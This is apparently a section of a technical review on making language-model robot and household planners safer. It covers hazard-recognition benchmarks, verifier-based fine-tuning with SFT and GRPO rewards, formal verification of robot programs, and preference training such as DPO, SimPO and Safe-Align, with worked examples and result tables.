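When the planner was given the inspector's warnings, Qwen 3 VL 32B dealt with 32.5% of the hazards instead of 19.7%, and with 71.1% of misused appliances instead of 0.7%. But divided attention does not seem to be the whole problem. The inspector identified 57.2% of all hazards, so the planner must have failed to act on at least four in ten correct warnings. For fire hazards, the warnings lowered the share dealt with from 71.2% to 43.7%, although the inspector identified nearly all of them. Some of what looks like unused knowledge may therefore be difficulty choosing the right response.

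Asking models about hazards can also mislead in both directions. Nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had inserted none. Given only images, Gemini 1.5-ER named 5.6% of the food-spoilage hazards but dealt with 93.5% of them. A model may act safely out of routine without identifying the danger when asked.

### Some models need examples more than rules

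Farag and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models. Before testing whole plans, they gave nine models 1,000 descriptions of a single action in a particular scene, half of them safe, and asked whether the action was safe. The same models then planned household tasks with different kinds of help. Some prompts contained general safety guidelines, written by GPT-5, that summarised the benchmark's hazards. Others contained two worked examples in which the plan avoided hazards, in place of two ordinary ones. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns give the share of tasks completed safely:

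| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | No safety help | Guidelines | Safe examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 35.8 | 67.5 | 58.0 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4 | 25.1 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 53.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 25.9 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 23.5 | 26.8 |

The first column covers single actions and the second covers whole plans in scenes with 12 hazards on average, so the difference between them doesn't measure unused knowledge. Qwen3-32B caught hazards in single actions 91.8% of the time. If it caught each of 12 hazards independently at that rate, only 36% of its plans would be free of hazards. Without safety help, 28% of its actual plans were. Qwen's safety failures could therefore come largely from small gaps in recognition that add up.

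For Gemini 3 Pro, the same calculation gives 91%, but only 37% of its plans were free of hazards, so small gaps in recognition can't explain its result. The calculation is crude, because a plan can avoid some hazards by luck and a model's errors are not independent, but the difference between the two models is large.

Gemini already recognised nearly every unsafe action, so the guidelines probably worked mainly as a reminder. They may also have taught it what the benchmark counts as a hazard. More than half the hazards in a typical scene concern the state in which the robot leaves the scene, and a sensible planner might not guess that an open cabinet counts as a hazard.

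Guidelines barely helped the open models, but examples roughly doubled the scores of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. An example shows what to do about a hazard, such as taking the metal spoon out of the microwave before heating the food, whereas a guideline leaves the model to work that out. This fits the result in *SafetyALFRED*, where a planner received a correct warning and still chose the wrong action.

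*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) tested 13 models on 942 scenarios. The models often rejected clearly unsafe commands but had trouble anticipating subtle dangers in the situation. For example, a model may know that it shouldn't help start a fire but not notice that its own plan could start one. A test that only measures refusals would miss this problem.

### Laboratory work

Recognising laboratory hazards takes more specialised knowledge than knowing not to leave a stove on, so missing knowledge should matter more in laboratories. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios from biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. GPT-4o scored 86.55% on the text-only multiple-choice questions, but no model reached 70% when it had to list the hazards in a scenario itself.

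Picking the right answer from four is easier than naming every hazard unprompted, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The second score also depended on answer length. GPT-4o-mini came first with 67.85%, ahead of the larger GPT-4o, because it listed more hazards and so had more chances to match the expected ones. When the researchers fixed the number of hazards in each answer, GPT-4o did better.

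In a separate test of which models lacked knowledge, Zhou and colleagues added a short text of general safety information on each question's topic, such as fume hoods, without revealing the answer. The accuracy of Vicuna 13B, a small open model, rose by almost 23 percentage points when it also reasoned step by step. The large commercial models gained little or got worse. The researchers conclude that the small models lacked knowledge and that the commercial ones probably had it already.

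The first conclusion is well supported. The second is weaker for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o wrote the hints, so they could hardly have contained information it lacked. In a related test, a program looked up relevant safety texts and added them to the prompt. This lowered the scores of most models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so giving a model relevant safety information doesn't ensure that the model applies it. The researchers suspect that the extra text distracted the models from details of the scenario.

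A more recent benchmark, *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), uses photographs of 164 laboratory tasks taken by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Models answered multiple-choice questions, and a more open test also required them to identify hazards and write a safe plan, or refuse if the task was too dangerous. GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% on the questions and 53.7% on the open test, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.1% and 52.6%. People scored 92.0% and 87.3%, so the open format alone can't explain the models' drop.

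GPT-5.2 scored 91.5% on multiple-choice questions about reasoning but only 69.3% on those about what the images showed. It may correctly answer that two chemicals should not be mixed and still misread the label on a bottle. The open score combines seeing, reasoning and planning, so the drop does not measure unused knowledge alone.

### Facts about the scene and the machine

In *SafetyALFRED*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse when it had to get the facts from images alone. It named 52.5% of the hazards, 40 points fewer than with a description, and dealt with 33.1%, down from 60.1%. The model and the hazards were the same, so a difference in general safety knowledge can't explain the gap. Lu and colleagues, who tested models on images, also conclude that the main obstacle is perceiving and recognising risks. Their finding is compatible with the unused knowledge in *SafetyALFRED*, because a model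 often misses the hazard when it has only images, but more often sees it and fails to act when it has a full description.

Some facts are not visible in a picture. If a robot has to move a cup that stands among other objects, it should move those objects first if its arm would hit them, but whether it would hit them depends on how that particular arm moves. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Planner*, trained a separate network in simulation to predict how many collisions each possible action would cause. Their program turned the predictions into plain sentences, for example that picking up the bowl is safest and picking up the apple is second safest, and gave them to GPT-4V, the planning model.

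In the scene with the most collisions, a cramped one around a chair, the predictions cut the average number of collisions from 10.59 to 6.21, while the success rate barely changed (83% without them, 82% with them). Collisions fell in all six simulated settings. GPT-4V had images of the scene in both conditions, so it lacked only a forecast of what the robot's movements would do there. With the forecast, it made safer choices without any training of its own. But six collisions in one task is still a lot, and the predictor covers only collisions.

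### Few tests use true base models

Nearly all these results come from models with general post-training, so they can't show whether a model learns about hazards by predicting text or during later training. SafePlan-Bench includes planners built on Llama-3-8B, but Huang, Ding and colleagues report results for them only after further training on household tasks.

The closest evidence is older and concerns everyday advice, not plans. *SafeText* (Levy, Allaway and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 367 situations, such as putting out a grease fire, each with safe and dangerous advice. It describes both as pretrained models without further fine-tuning, but OpenAI was by then also offering instruction-tuned models under the GPT-3 name, so only GPT-2 is certainly a base model.

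GPT-2 gave the safe advice a higher probability than the dangerous advice in only 44% of the situations. A flaw in the test may explain this low score, even if GPT-2 had some knowledge of which advice was safe. The dangerous advice came from joke posts on Reddit, while paid workers wrote the safe advice. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, so the dangerous advice may have been more similar to its training text.

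People judged only 1.5% of the advice written by GPT-2 and 0.5% of the advice written by GPT-3 to be physically dangerous. These low rates are not good evidence of safety knowledge, because many answers contained nothing to act on, such as telling someone with headaches that they are not alone. GPT-3 recognised 75.9% of the dangerous advice when asked whether it could cause harm, but the model tested may have been instruction-tuned.

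## How does training on verified plans make plans executable and safe?

When a task comes with a written safety rule, a program can check whether a plan obeys it without anyone having to judge whether the danger is real. The same program can help train the model by selecting correct plans for it to copy and by scoring the plans it writes. Fan and colleagues used both methods in SafeGen-LLM. Their best model, Qwen3-14B, solved 1% of the test problems before this training and 95.5% after.

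### Making problems with known answers

Fan and colleagues used existing programs to generate ordinary problems in Blocksworld, Ferry, Grippers and Spanner. They removed duplicates and checked that a classical planner could solve the rest. Then they added safety rules like those a real robot might need. For example, the boat in Ferry must visit certain places before it delivers a car, and the worker in Spanner must tighten the nuts in a given order. OPTIC solved each problem again with its rules, and only plans that passed VAL's check became training examples. According to the paper, plans for the original problems don't solve the new ones, so a model can't do well by ignoring the rules.

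The procedure only works for problems that a classical planner can already solve. The paper's main text reports 1,000 training problems per domain, 500 for each of two stages, but its appendix reports 500 used in both. If the appendix is right, the second stage gave the model more practice on problems whose answers it had already copied in the first.

### Copying correct plans

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the verified plans. Training reduces the loss

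$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the verified plan, $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model writes exactly that plan. If this probability is 1%, the loss is 4.6, and at 50% it is 0.7. The model went through the examples three times.

Copying has two weaknesses as a way to teach safety. A problem may have several correct plans, but the model is trained to match only the one that OPTIC found. The loss also doesn't reflect how much each error matters. In the block problem, the safe plan puts B on the table and the unsafe one stacks B on the fragile block A. Giving the correct word a low probability there adds no more to the loss than giving any other word in the correct plan the same probability.

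### Scoring the model's own plans

The second stage, GRPO, lets the model learn from its own mistakes. For each problem the model writes eight plans, VAL sorts them into the five outcomes, and a program gives each plan a reward $r$. The *advantage* of plan $i$ in a group of $K$ plans is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j$$

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative one less likely. A small penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

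The rewards for the five outcomes are:

| Outcome | Reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Format error | −1 | None |
| Safety violation | −0.9 to −0.6 | How far the plan ran |
| Precondition violation | −0.6 to −0.3 | How far the plan ran |
| Goal not satisfied | −0.4 to −0.1 | Share of the goal achieved |
| Success | 1 | None |

Within a range from $r^-$ to $r^+$, the reward is

$$r = r^- + (r^+ - r^-)\,\rho$$

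For a violation, $\rho$ is the step at which the plan first went wrong, divided by the length of OPTIC's plan. Dividing by the length of the model's own plan would let the model raise its score by writing shorter plans. For an unfinished plan, $\rho$ is the share of goal facts that hold at the end. This partial credit distinguishes near misses from plans that fail badly. A simpler reward would use only VAL's verdict, roughly as *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) does.

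Suppose the five answers to the block problem formed one group. The reference plan has four steps, and the average reward is −0.335.

| Answer | Outcome | $\rho$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Format error | – | −1.000 | −0.665 |
| pick-up(C), stack(C, B) | Precondition violation at step 1 | 1/4 | −0.525 | −0.190 |
| unstack(B, C), put-down(B) | Goal not satisfied | 0/1 | −0.400 | −0.065 |
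| unstack(B, C), stack(B, A), pick-up(C), stack(C, B) | Safety violation at step 2 | 2/4 | −0.750 | −0.415 |
| unstack(B, C), put-down(B), pick-up(C), stack(C, B) | Success | – | 1.000 | 1.335 |

Fan and colleagues state that the ranges must not overlap, so that a worse kind of failure never scores higher than a milder one, but the ranges in their appendix overlap between −0.4 and −0.3. For example, adding stack(C, B) to the end of the third answer, when the hand is empty, breaks a precondition at step 3. The plan then scores −0.375, slightly higher than without the impossible action. Partial credit also counts steps that don't help, so a model can get some by picking up a block and putting it down again before making its mistake.

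A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of plans that all get the same reward, because their advantages are all zero. This is one reason to begin with easy problems, on which at least some plans are likely to work. Fan and colleagues scored each problem's difficulty by its size, such as the square of the number of blocks, and sorted each domain into the easiest 40%, the next 40% and the hardest 20%. The share of easy problems fell from 70% early in training to 20% by the last phase, while the share of hard ones rose from 5% to 40%.

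This schedule can't have worked as intended in Grippers. Every problem has one robot and three objects in three or four rooms, so there are only two possible difficulty scores, too few to sort the problems into three levels by size. The researchers did not train a version without the schedule, so nobody knows how much it helped.

### Should a broken plan outrank a dangerous one?

In the table, the plan that fails at its first step earns −0.525, while the plan that reaches the goal by endangering A earns −0.75. Fan and colleagues deliberately penalize safety violations more than precondition violations, arguing that a safety violation breaks an explicit rule of the domain, whereas a precondition violation is a local misuse of an action and does not necessarily lead to danger.

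The order makes little difference when the group contains a successful plan, because training then discourages both failures, but it matters more when every plan fails. Without the successful answer, the average in the example drops to −0.669. The broken plan's advantage becomes +0.144 and the dangerous plan's becomes −0.081, so training would make the model more likely to try to pick up C while B is still on top of it. Groups with no successful plan are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, about 43% of its groups of eight will have none.

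Whether this is a good trade-off depends on whether anything checks the plans before the robot runs them. If a validator does, neither plan will run, and the dangerous plan is then arguably the better one to learn from, since changing one action would make it correct. If nothing checks the plans, the order makes more sense, though a robot that tries to pull C out from under B may also cause harm.

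The rewards also give the model a reason to stop early. An unfinished plan that breaks no rule earns at least −0.4. Suppose that finishing the plan succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a safety violation worth −0.75. Finishing has the higher expected reward only if

$$p - 0.75(1-p) > -0.4, \quad \text{that is, } p > 0.2$$

So a model with less than a one-in-five chance of finishing safely would do better to give up. The results show no sign of this, since unfinished plans became rarer during GRPO.

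Later in 2026, members of the same team reversed the order. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, gave precondition violations −0.9 to −0.7, safety violations −0.6 to −0.4 and unfinished plans −0.3 to −0.1. These ranges do not overlap. The partial credit is different too. A classical planner works out the length of the shortest plan to the goal from the start, $d_{\text{init}}$, and from the point where the plan went wrong or ended, $d_{\text{res}}$. Apart from a tiny constant, the measure of progress is

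$$\phi = \frac{d_{\text{init}} - d_{\text{res}}}{d_{\text{init}} + d_{\text{res}}}$$

Moving a block back and forth no longer earns a reward, because it doesn't bring the plan any closer to the goal. In the block problem, the plan that fails at once would get −0.80. The dangerous plan is two steps from the goal when it breaks the rule, so it would get −0.47. Neither team trained the same model with both orders, so it isn't known whether the order affects the trained planner's safety.

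### What each stage changed

These are the results for the two SafeGen-LLM models that trained on all four domains, as numbers of plans out of 200:

| Model | Stage | Success | Format error | Precondition violation | Safety violation | Goal not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Before | 2 | 51 | 120 | 23 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | After SFT | 174 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | After GRPO | 191 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
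| Llama-8B | Before | 0 | 111 | 81 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama-8B | After SFT | 144 | 0 | 36 | 13 | 7 |
| Llama-8B | After GRPO | 171 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 3 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT, which removed all 162 format errors and cut precondition violations from 201 to 52. GRPO then cut precondition violations to 30 and had its largest proportional effect on safety violations, which fell from 21 to 5. After both stages, Qwen solved 95.5% of the problems and Llama 85.5%. Blocksworld remained the hardest domain for both, at 88% for Qwen and 78% for Llama.

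The safety improvement is larger than it looks from the raw counts, because far more plans run long enough to break a safety rule after training. Among plans that passed the format and precondition checks, 31 of 37 broke a safety rule before training, compared with 21 of 348 after SFT and five of 370 after GRPO.

A third model, Mistral-7B, was trained only on Blocksworld. Its success rate rose from 0% to 66% after SFT and to 82% after GRPO, while its safety violation rate rose from 2% to 10% and then fell to 4%. Before SFT, 98% of its plans had failed on a precondition, so the rise in violations during SFT doesn't mean the model became less safe.

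The gains from GRPO are too large to be explained by the small test set, but they may not all come from learning by reward. GRPO also gave the models more training, on either new problems or the same ones again. A fair control would give the models the same amount of extra training with SFT, but Fan and colleagues do not report one.

Qwen's one remaining safety violation was in Grippers. One violation in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8% on similar problems. The rate also counts only violations of the rules in the task file. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes these rules as covering the discrete states that a plan visits, so they don't rule out a robot arm hitting something between states.

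### Do the safety rules in the training data matter?

SFT on any correct plans might teach a model the notation and the preconditions. To find out what the safety rules add, Xu and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-4B on equally large sets of correct plans, without GRPO. One set came from problems without safety rules. In another, all the problems had rules, but in half of them the rule did not change the plan that a planner would have chosen without it. In the last set, every rule prohibited the plan that a planner would otherwise have chosen but allowed a different one.

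| Training plans | Success | Reached the goal, safely or not | Unsafe among those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 3.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Half the rules change the plan | 53.0% | 56.0% | 5.4% |
| All the rules change the plan | 59.0% | 59.5% | 0.8% |

A model trained only to copy ordinary plans broke the safety rules in 28 of the 35 plans that reached the goal. The test made violations likely, because every rule in it forbids the plan that a planner would otherwise have chosen. It is harder to explain why so few of the model's plans reached the goal. Its training had not included prompts with safety rules, so these prompts may have disrupted its planning in general.

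The results leave little doubt that the training plans should include safety rules. The evidence for using only rules that change the plan is weaker, because the last two versions produced six unsafe plans and one unsafe plan, and the confidence intervals for their success rates overlap.

The three models in *SLoSa* solved 59.0% to 67.0% of the test problems after SFT, and 70.5% to 76.0% after GRPO was added. Safety violations were already at 1% or less after SFT, so nearly all of the gain came from plans that could now run. Qwen3-14B reached 76.0%, compared with 95.5% in *SafeGen-LLM*. *SLoSa* used fewer training problems and gave half of its prompts in ordinary language, and its test problems may have been harder. The 95.5% is a result for one set of problems and shouldn't be taken as the general success rate of this kind of training.

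### Do the trained models beat frontier models?

Fan and colleagues say that SafeGen-LLM outperforms frontier models with orders of magnitude more parameters. They base this claim on a comparison with GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, whose size OpenAI has not published. GPT-5 Nano solved 18% of the problems in Blocksworld, 20% in Ferry and 94% in Grippers. The Blocksworld and Ferry rules are about the order of events, while the Grippers rule bans the use of one gripper, so GPT-5 Nano may have had particular trouble with rules about order. The paper doesn't break down the model's errors.

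GPT-5.2 did far better. It solved all 48 problems in each of two domains in the paper's speed trial against classical planners. The researchers say the problems were too complex for their own trained models. They don't say whether the problems included safety rules, but Fast Downward, one of the classical planners, does not normally support PDDL3 constraints, which suggests that the problems had no such rules. The trial is a good reason not to treat GPT-5 Nano as a stand-in for frontier models, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would beat SafeGen-LLM on safe planning.

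Xu and colleagues made a better comparison by giving untuned models the same test as their trained models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26.5% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31.0%. Both failed mainly by breaking preconditions. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a precondition in 73.0% of its plans and a safety rule in 0.5%, while Claude broke a precondition in 55.5% and a safety rule in none. The early failures may again have hidden dangerous plans.

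But the prompt called for the plan directly, with no written reasoning first, and that may account for much of the gap. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested open models with no documented training in planning on 500 planning problems without added safety rules, and let them reason first. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 10.4% of the problems, the 14-billion version 54.8% and the 32-billion version 82.8%. These percentages can't be compared with those of the trained planners, because the problems were different. They do show that a model can solve many planning problems by reasoning alone, and a fair test would have let the frontier models reason too.

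The trained models' clearest advantage is that they are small and answer quickly. The trained Qwen3-4B in *SLoSa* typically took 18 seconds per plan on a computer that drew about 18 watts and was small enough to fit in a robot. In one of the *SafeInferCom* tests, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B needed about 5,200 tokens per answer, which would take about 20 minutes on the same computer.

### Checking every branch of a robot program

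VAL checks one sequence of actions from one starting state. A robot's plan may also be a program that reacts to what the robot sees, and the checker must then consider everything that might happen while the program runs. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) trained a model on programs that had passed such a check.

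Their method turns each program into an automaton, which is a diagram of the states the program can be in and the moves between them. It then combines this with a model of the surroundings in which anything the robot can observe may appear or disappear at any moment. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run, compares the result with the safety rules. One rule for a driving robot is

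$$\mathbf{G}(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\,\text{publish velocity})$$

It means that at every moment ($\mathbf{G}$), if the robot sees a pedestrian, then at the next step ($\mathbf{X}$) it must not send a command to move.

One program that GPT-4o-mini wrote for turning right at a junction stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The checker found the case in which a second pedestrian arrives after the stop, which a few trial runs might never have produced. Another of the model's programs for the same task passed the check.

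Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 prompts paired with programs that had passed verification. They report that the probability of satisfying the driving rules rose by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. On tasks for other robots, the average gain was 30 percent. But a single worked example in the prompt had the same effect on the driving tasks without any training. The model could evidently already write compliant programs and needed only a hint about their form, which fits the reliability hypothesis.

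The check also doesn't test whether the robot does its job. A program that never moves the robot can satisfy the rule about pedestrians, and the researchers report how often programs obeyed the rules but not how often they completed the task. SafeGen-LLM's reward, by contrast, gives its highest score only to plans that are safe and reach the goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) had earlier used feedback from automata to train Llama 2 7B to write driving controllers.

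Yang and colleagues also claim to prove that safe programs remain safe when a robot runs them one after another, provided that the handover breaks no rule. This is true for rules like the one above, which connect one moment with the next, but not for rules that depend on a longer history. Suppose a worker may enter the tool shed only once. Two programs that each send the worker in once, midway through, pass the check separately and have a harmless handover, but together they break the rule. A planner that combines verified parts would still need to check the whole plan against such rules.

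### Teaching a model to keep track of the state

Precondition violations were the most common remaining error in both SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa. Both methods train the model to write only the actions, so it never has to write down what each action changes.

In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) used a two-phase method called PDDL-Instruct to train models to plan. In the first phase, the model learns from correct and deliberately faulty plans, each with an explanation of why its steps work or fail. In the second, the model writes its own plans as a sequence of states and actions. A plan validator called VAL checks each step, and the model trains on the results for up to 15 rounds.

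One part of the training loss in the second phase compares the state $s$ that the model wrote with the correct state $s'$:

$$d(s, s') = |s \setminus s'| + |s' \setminus s|$$

The distance between two states is the number of facts that appear in one but not the other. After unstack(B, C), block C is clear. If the model gets everything else right but omits this fact, the distance is 1, and the training signal points to the fact that the next action needs. This count changes in whole steps, so training by small adjustments can't use it directly, and the published formulas don't show how the researchers solved this problem.

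Verma and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 100 tasks in each of three domains. Mystery Blocksworld is the block puzzle with its names disguised, and Logistics is about moving packages by truck and plane. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the model solved:

| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| First phase only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
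| Second phase only, detailed feedback | 72 | 17 | 45 |
| Both, told only whether each action is valid | 89 | 49 | 72 |
| Both, also told what went wrong | 94 | 64 | 79 |

Each phase helped by itself, and the two together did better than either alone. Feedback that identified the failed precondition was more useful than feedback that only marked an action as invalid. The five-point difference in Blocksworld could be chance, but the detailed feedback did better in every comparison, including those with GPT-4. GPT-4's final scores of 91%, 59% and 78% are harder to interpret, because its weights are not public and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers applied their own loss functions to it.

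Another way to avoid precondition violations is to leave the planning to a classical planner. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), the model learns to turn a description in ordinary language into PDDL files, which the planner Fast Downward tries to solve. The model's reward depends on whether the planner reaches the goal. The resulting plan is sound for the problem as the model wrote it, but the planner can succeed even if the PDDL files leave out something the person asked for, including a safety rule.

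PDDL-Instruct did not include safety constraints, so its results show whether plans are executable, not whether they are safe. The method could probably handle such constraints, since a model that writes out every state could also note whether each constraint still holds. None of these experiments tested this.

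## How are models taught to prefer the safer decision?

If the block problem says only that A is fragile, VAL accepts both the safe four-step plan and the one that stacks B on A, so a reward based on its verdict gives them the same score. A developer can still show the model which plan is better. A *safety-critical decision preference* is a ranking of two workable plans by the harm they risk:

$$y_w \succ y_l \mid x$$

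Here $x$ is the task. The preferred plan, $y_w$, puts B on the table, and the rejected plan, $y_l$, stacks B on A. Both plans reach the goal of having C on B, so they differ only in safety. If the rejected plan also missed the goal, the model might learn to avoid unfinished plans without learning anything about fragile blocks.

### Why use pairs instead of rewards?

A reward assigns a number to every outcome, so somebody has to decide in advance how much each kind of harm counts against success. SafeGen-LLM's reward, for example, scores dangerous plans below most broken ones. Once these numbers are set, a program can score any plan the model writes, even one with mistakes that nobody foresaw.

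A pair needs only a judgement about which plan is worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers. Pairs can also include hazards that no formal rule covers. They show the model what to avoid, whereas SFT shows it only what to copy.

But a fixed collection of pairs covers only the mistakes someone thought to include. It also doesn't record how much worse the rejected plan is, so a stove left on may count no more than a light left on.

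### Turning a comparison into a training loss

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, explains comparisons by hidden scores. If each plan has a score $r$, the chance that a judge prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%.

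The older way to use this model has two stages. The developer first trains a separate network, the reward model, to give scores that fit the recorded preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the planner $\pi$ to earn high scores without moving too far from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

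$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the reward model. For any given scores, the best planner is already known:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean adding up every possible plan, which is impractical. But solving the equation for the score gives

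$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both plans in a pair belong to the same task, so $Z(x)$ disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains depends only on how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of each plan:

$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

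$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

The loss rewards a change relative to the reference model, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the model will usually write a safe plan. Suppose the reference model writes the safe block plan 10% of the time and the unsafe one 40%. If training changes these to 15% and 30%, the loss with $\beta = 1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.41, but the model still writes the unsafe plan twice as often as the safe one. The loss would also be 0.41 if the two probabilities had fallen to 5% and 10%, leaving 85% for other plans that might not work.

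Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found this mismatch in chat models. After DPO, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Their alternative drops the reference model and uses that average as the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

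$|y|$ is the length of the answer, and $\gamma$ is a *margin*, the lead the preferred answer should have. Dividing by length matters for safety because the safe plan is often the longer one, as when a robot must locate a knife's handle before grasping it. Longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities, so according to Meng and colleagues, a loss based on totals would make the model inflate the probability of long answers, which can damage their quality.

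### How Safe-Align makes its pairs

Huang, Ding and colleagues adapted SimPO to household plans in a method called Safe-Align. Their safety prompt had made only a modest difference to GPT-4's plans, even though it listed all eight types of hazard in SafePlan-Bench with examples such as stoves, knives and taps.

They made the training pairs in four steps:

1. They filtered ActivityPrograms, a collection of household tasks with plans for VirtualHome, for length and hazards, and treated the remaining plans as safe.
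2. A language model received each safe plan and a prompt designed to make it write an unsafe version.
3. A program checked that the unsafe version could run.
4. People reviewed the results. If a version was too short or had no hazard, the model wrote another.

This gave 1,809 pairs. The third step keeps the planner from learning to reject plans merely because they are broken. But the safe plans come from the dataset and the unsafe ones from a language model, so they may also differ in style, and the planner could learn to prefer the dataset's style.

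Safe and unsafe plans often begin with the same actions. Huang, Ding and colleagues wanted training to focus on the point where they part, so they gave the first $k$ shared actions a lower weight, $\mu$, in the score:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\left(\mu\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \pi_\theta(a_i) + \sum_{i=k+1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(a_i)\right)$$

Each probability depends on the task and the earlier actions, and $|y|$ is now the number of actions. The settings were $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.75$.

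The two block plans share unstack(B, C) and part at step two. Suppose that at this point the model gives the safe action, put-down(B), a probability of 30% and the unsafe one, stack(B, A), 60%, and that it rates the last two actions equally in both plans. The scores then differ by

$$\frac{2}{4}\log\frac{0.3}{0.6} = -0.35$$

Subtracting the margin gives −1.35, for a loss of 1.58. To reach the margin, the model would have to make put-down(B) about 7.4 times as likely as stack(B, A). In a 20-step plan with one dangerous action, the ratio would have to be about 22,000 to one, because dividing by length averages the effect of a single decision over the whole plan.

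The weight $\mu$ makes no difference in this example. A shared action has the same probability in both plans, so it cancels out when the plans are equally long. For plans of different lengths, the shared actions add

$$\beta\mu P\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

to the difference in scores, where $P$ is the sum of their log-probabilities. If the safe plan is longer, this amount grows as the shared actions become *less* likely, so the loss gives the model a small incentive to unlearn correct steps. A weight of 0.75 reduces that incentive by a quarter. This may explain any benefit from the weight better than the idea that it directs attention to the dangerous step. The settings also include a weight for SFT, which suggests that the model went on copying safe plans during this stage. That would work against the same incentive.

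### Did the plans become safer, and at what cost?

Before the preference stage, each model learned from about 9,600 household examples through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table compares the models before and after the preference stage. SafeRisks is the set of tasks in SafePlan-Bench. The last two columns are counts out of 199 VirtualHome tasks, calculated from the published percentages.

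| Starting model | Training | Safe plans on SafeRisks | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | LoRA | 79.09% | 139 | 131 |
| Llama-3-8B | Safe-Align | 86.04% | 138 | 136 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LoRA | 78.64% | 146 | 135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Safe-Align | 86.38% | 145 | 139 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | LoRA | 79.72% | 150 | 130 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Safe-Align | 85.25% | 137 | 133 |

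These models became much less likely to write a dangerous plan but only slightly more likely to write a safe one that worked. Safety on SafeRisks rose by 5.5 to 7.7 points, too much to attribute to the choice of test tasks, but that score doesn't measure whether the plans worked. In VirtualHome, where the researchers measured both safety and task completion, the number of tasks completed safely rose by only three to five.

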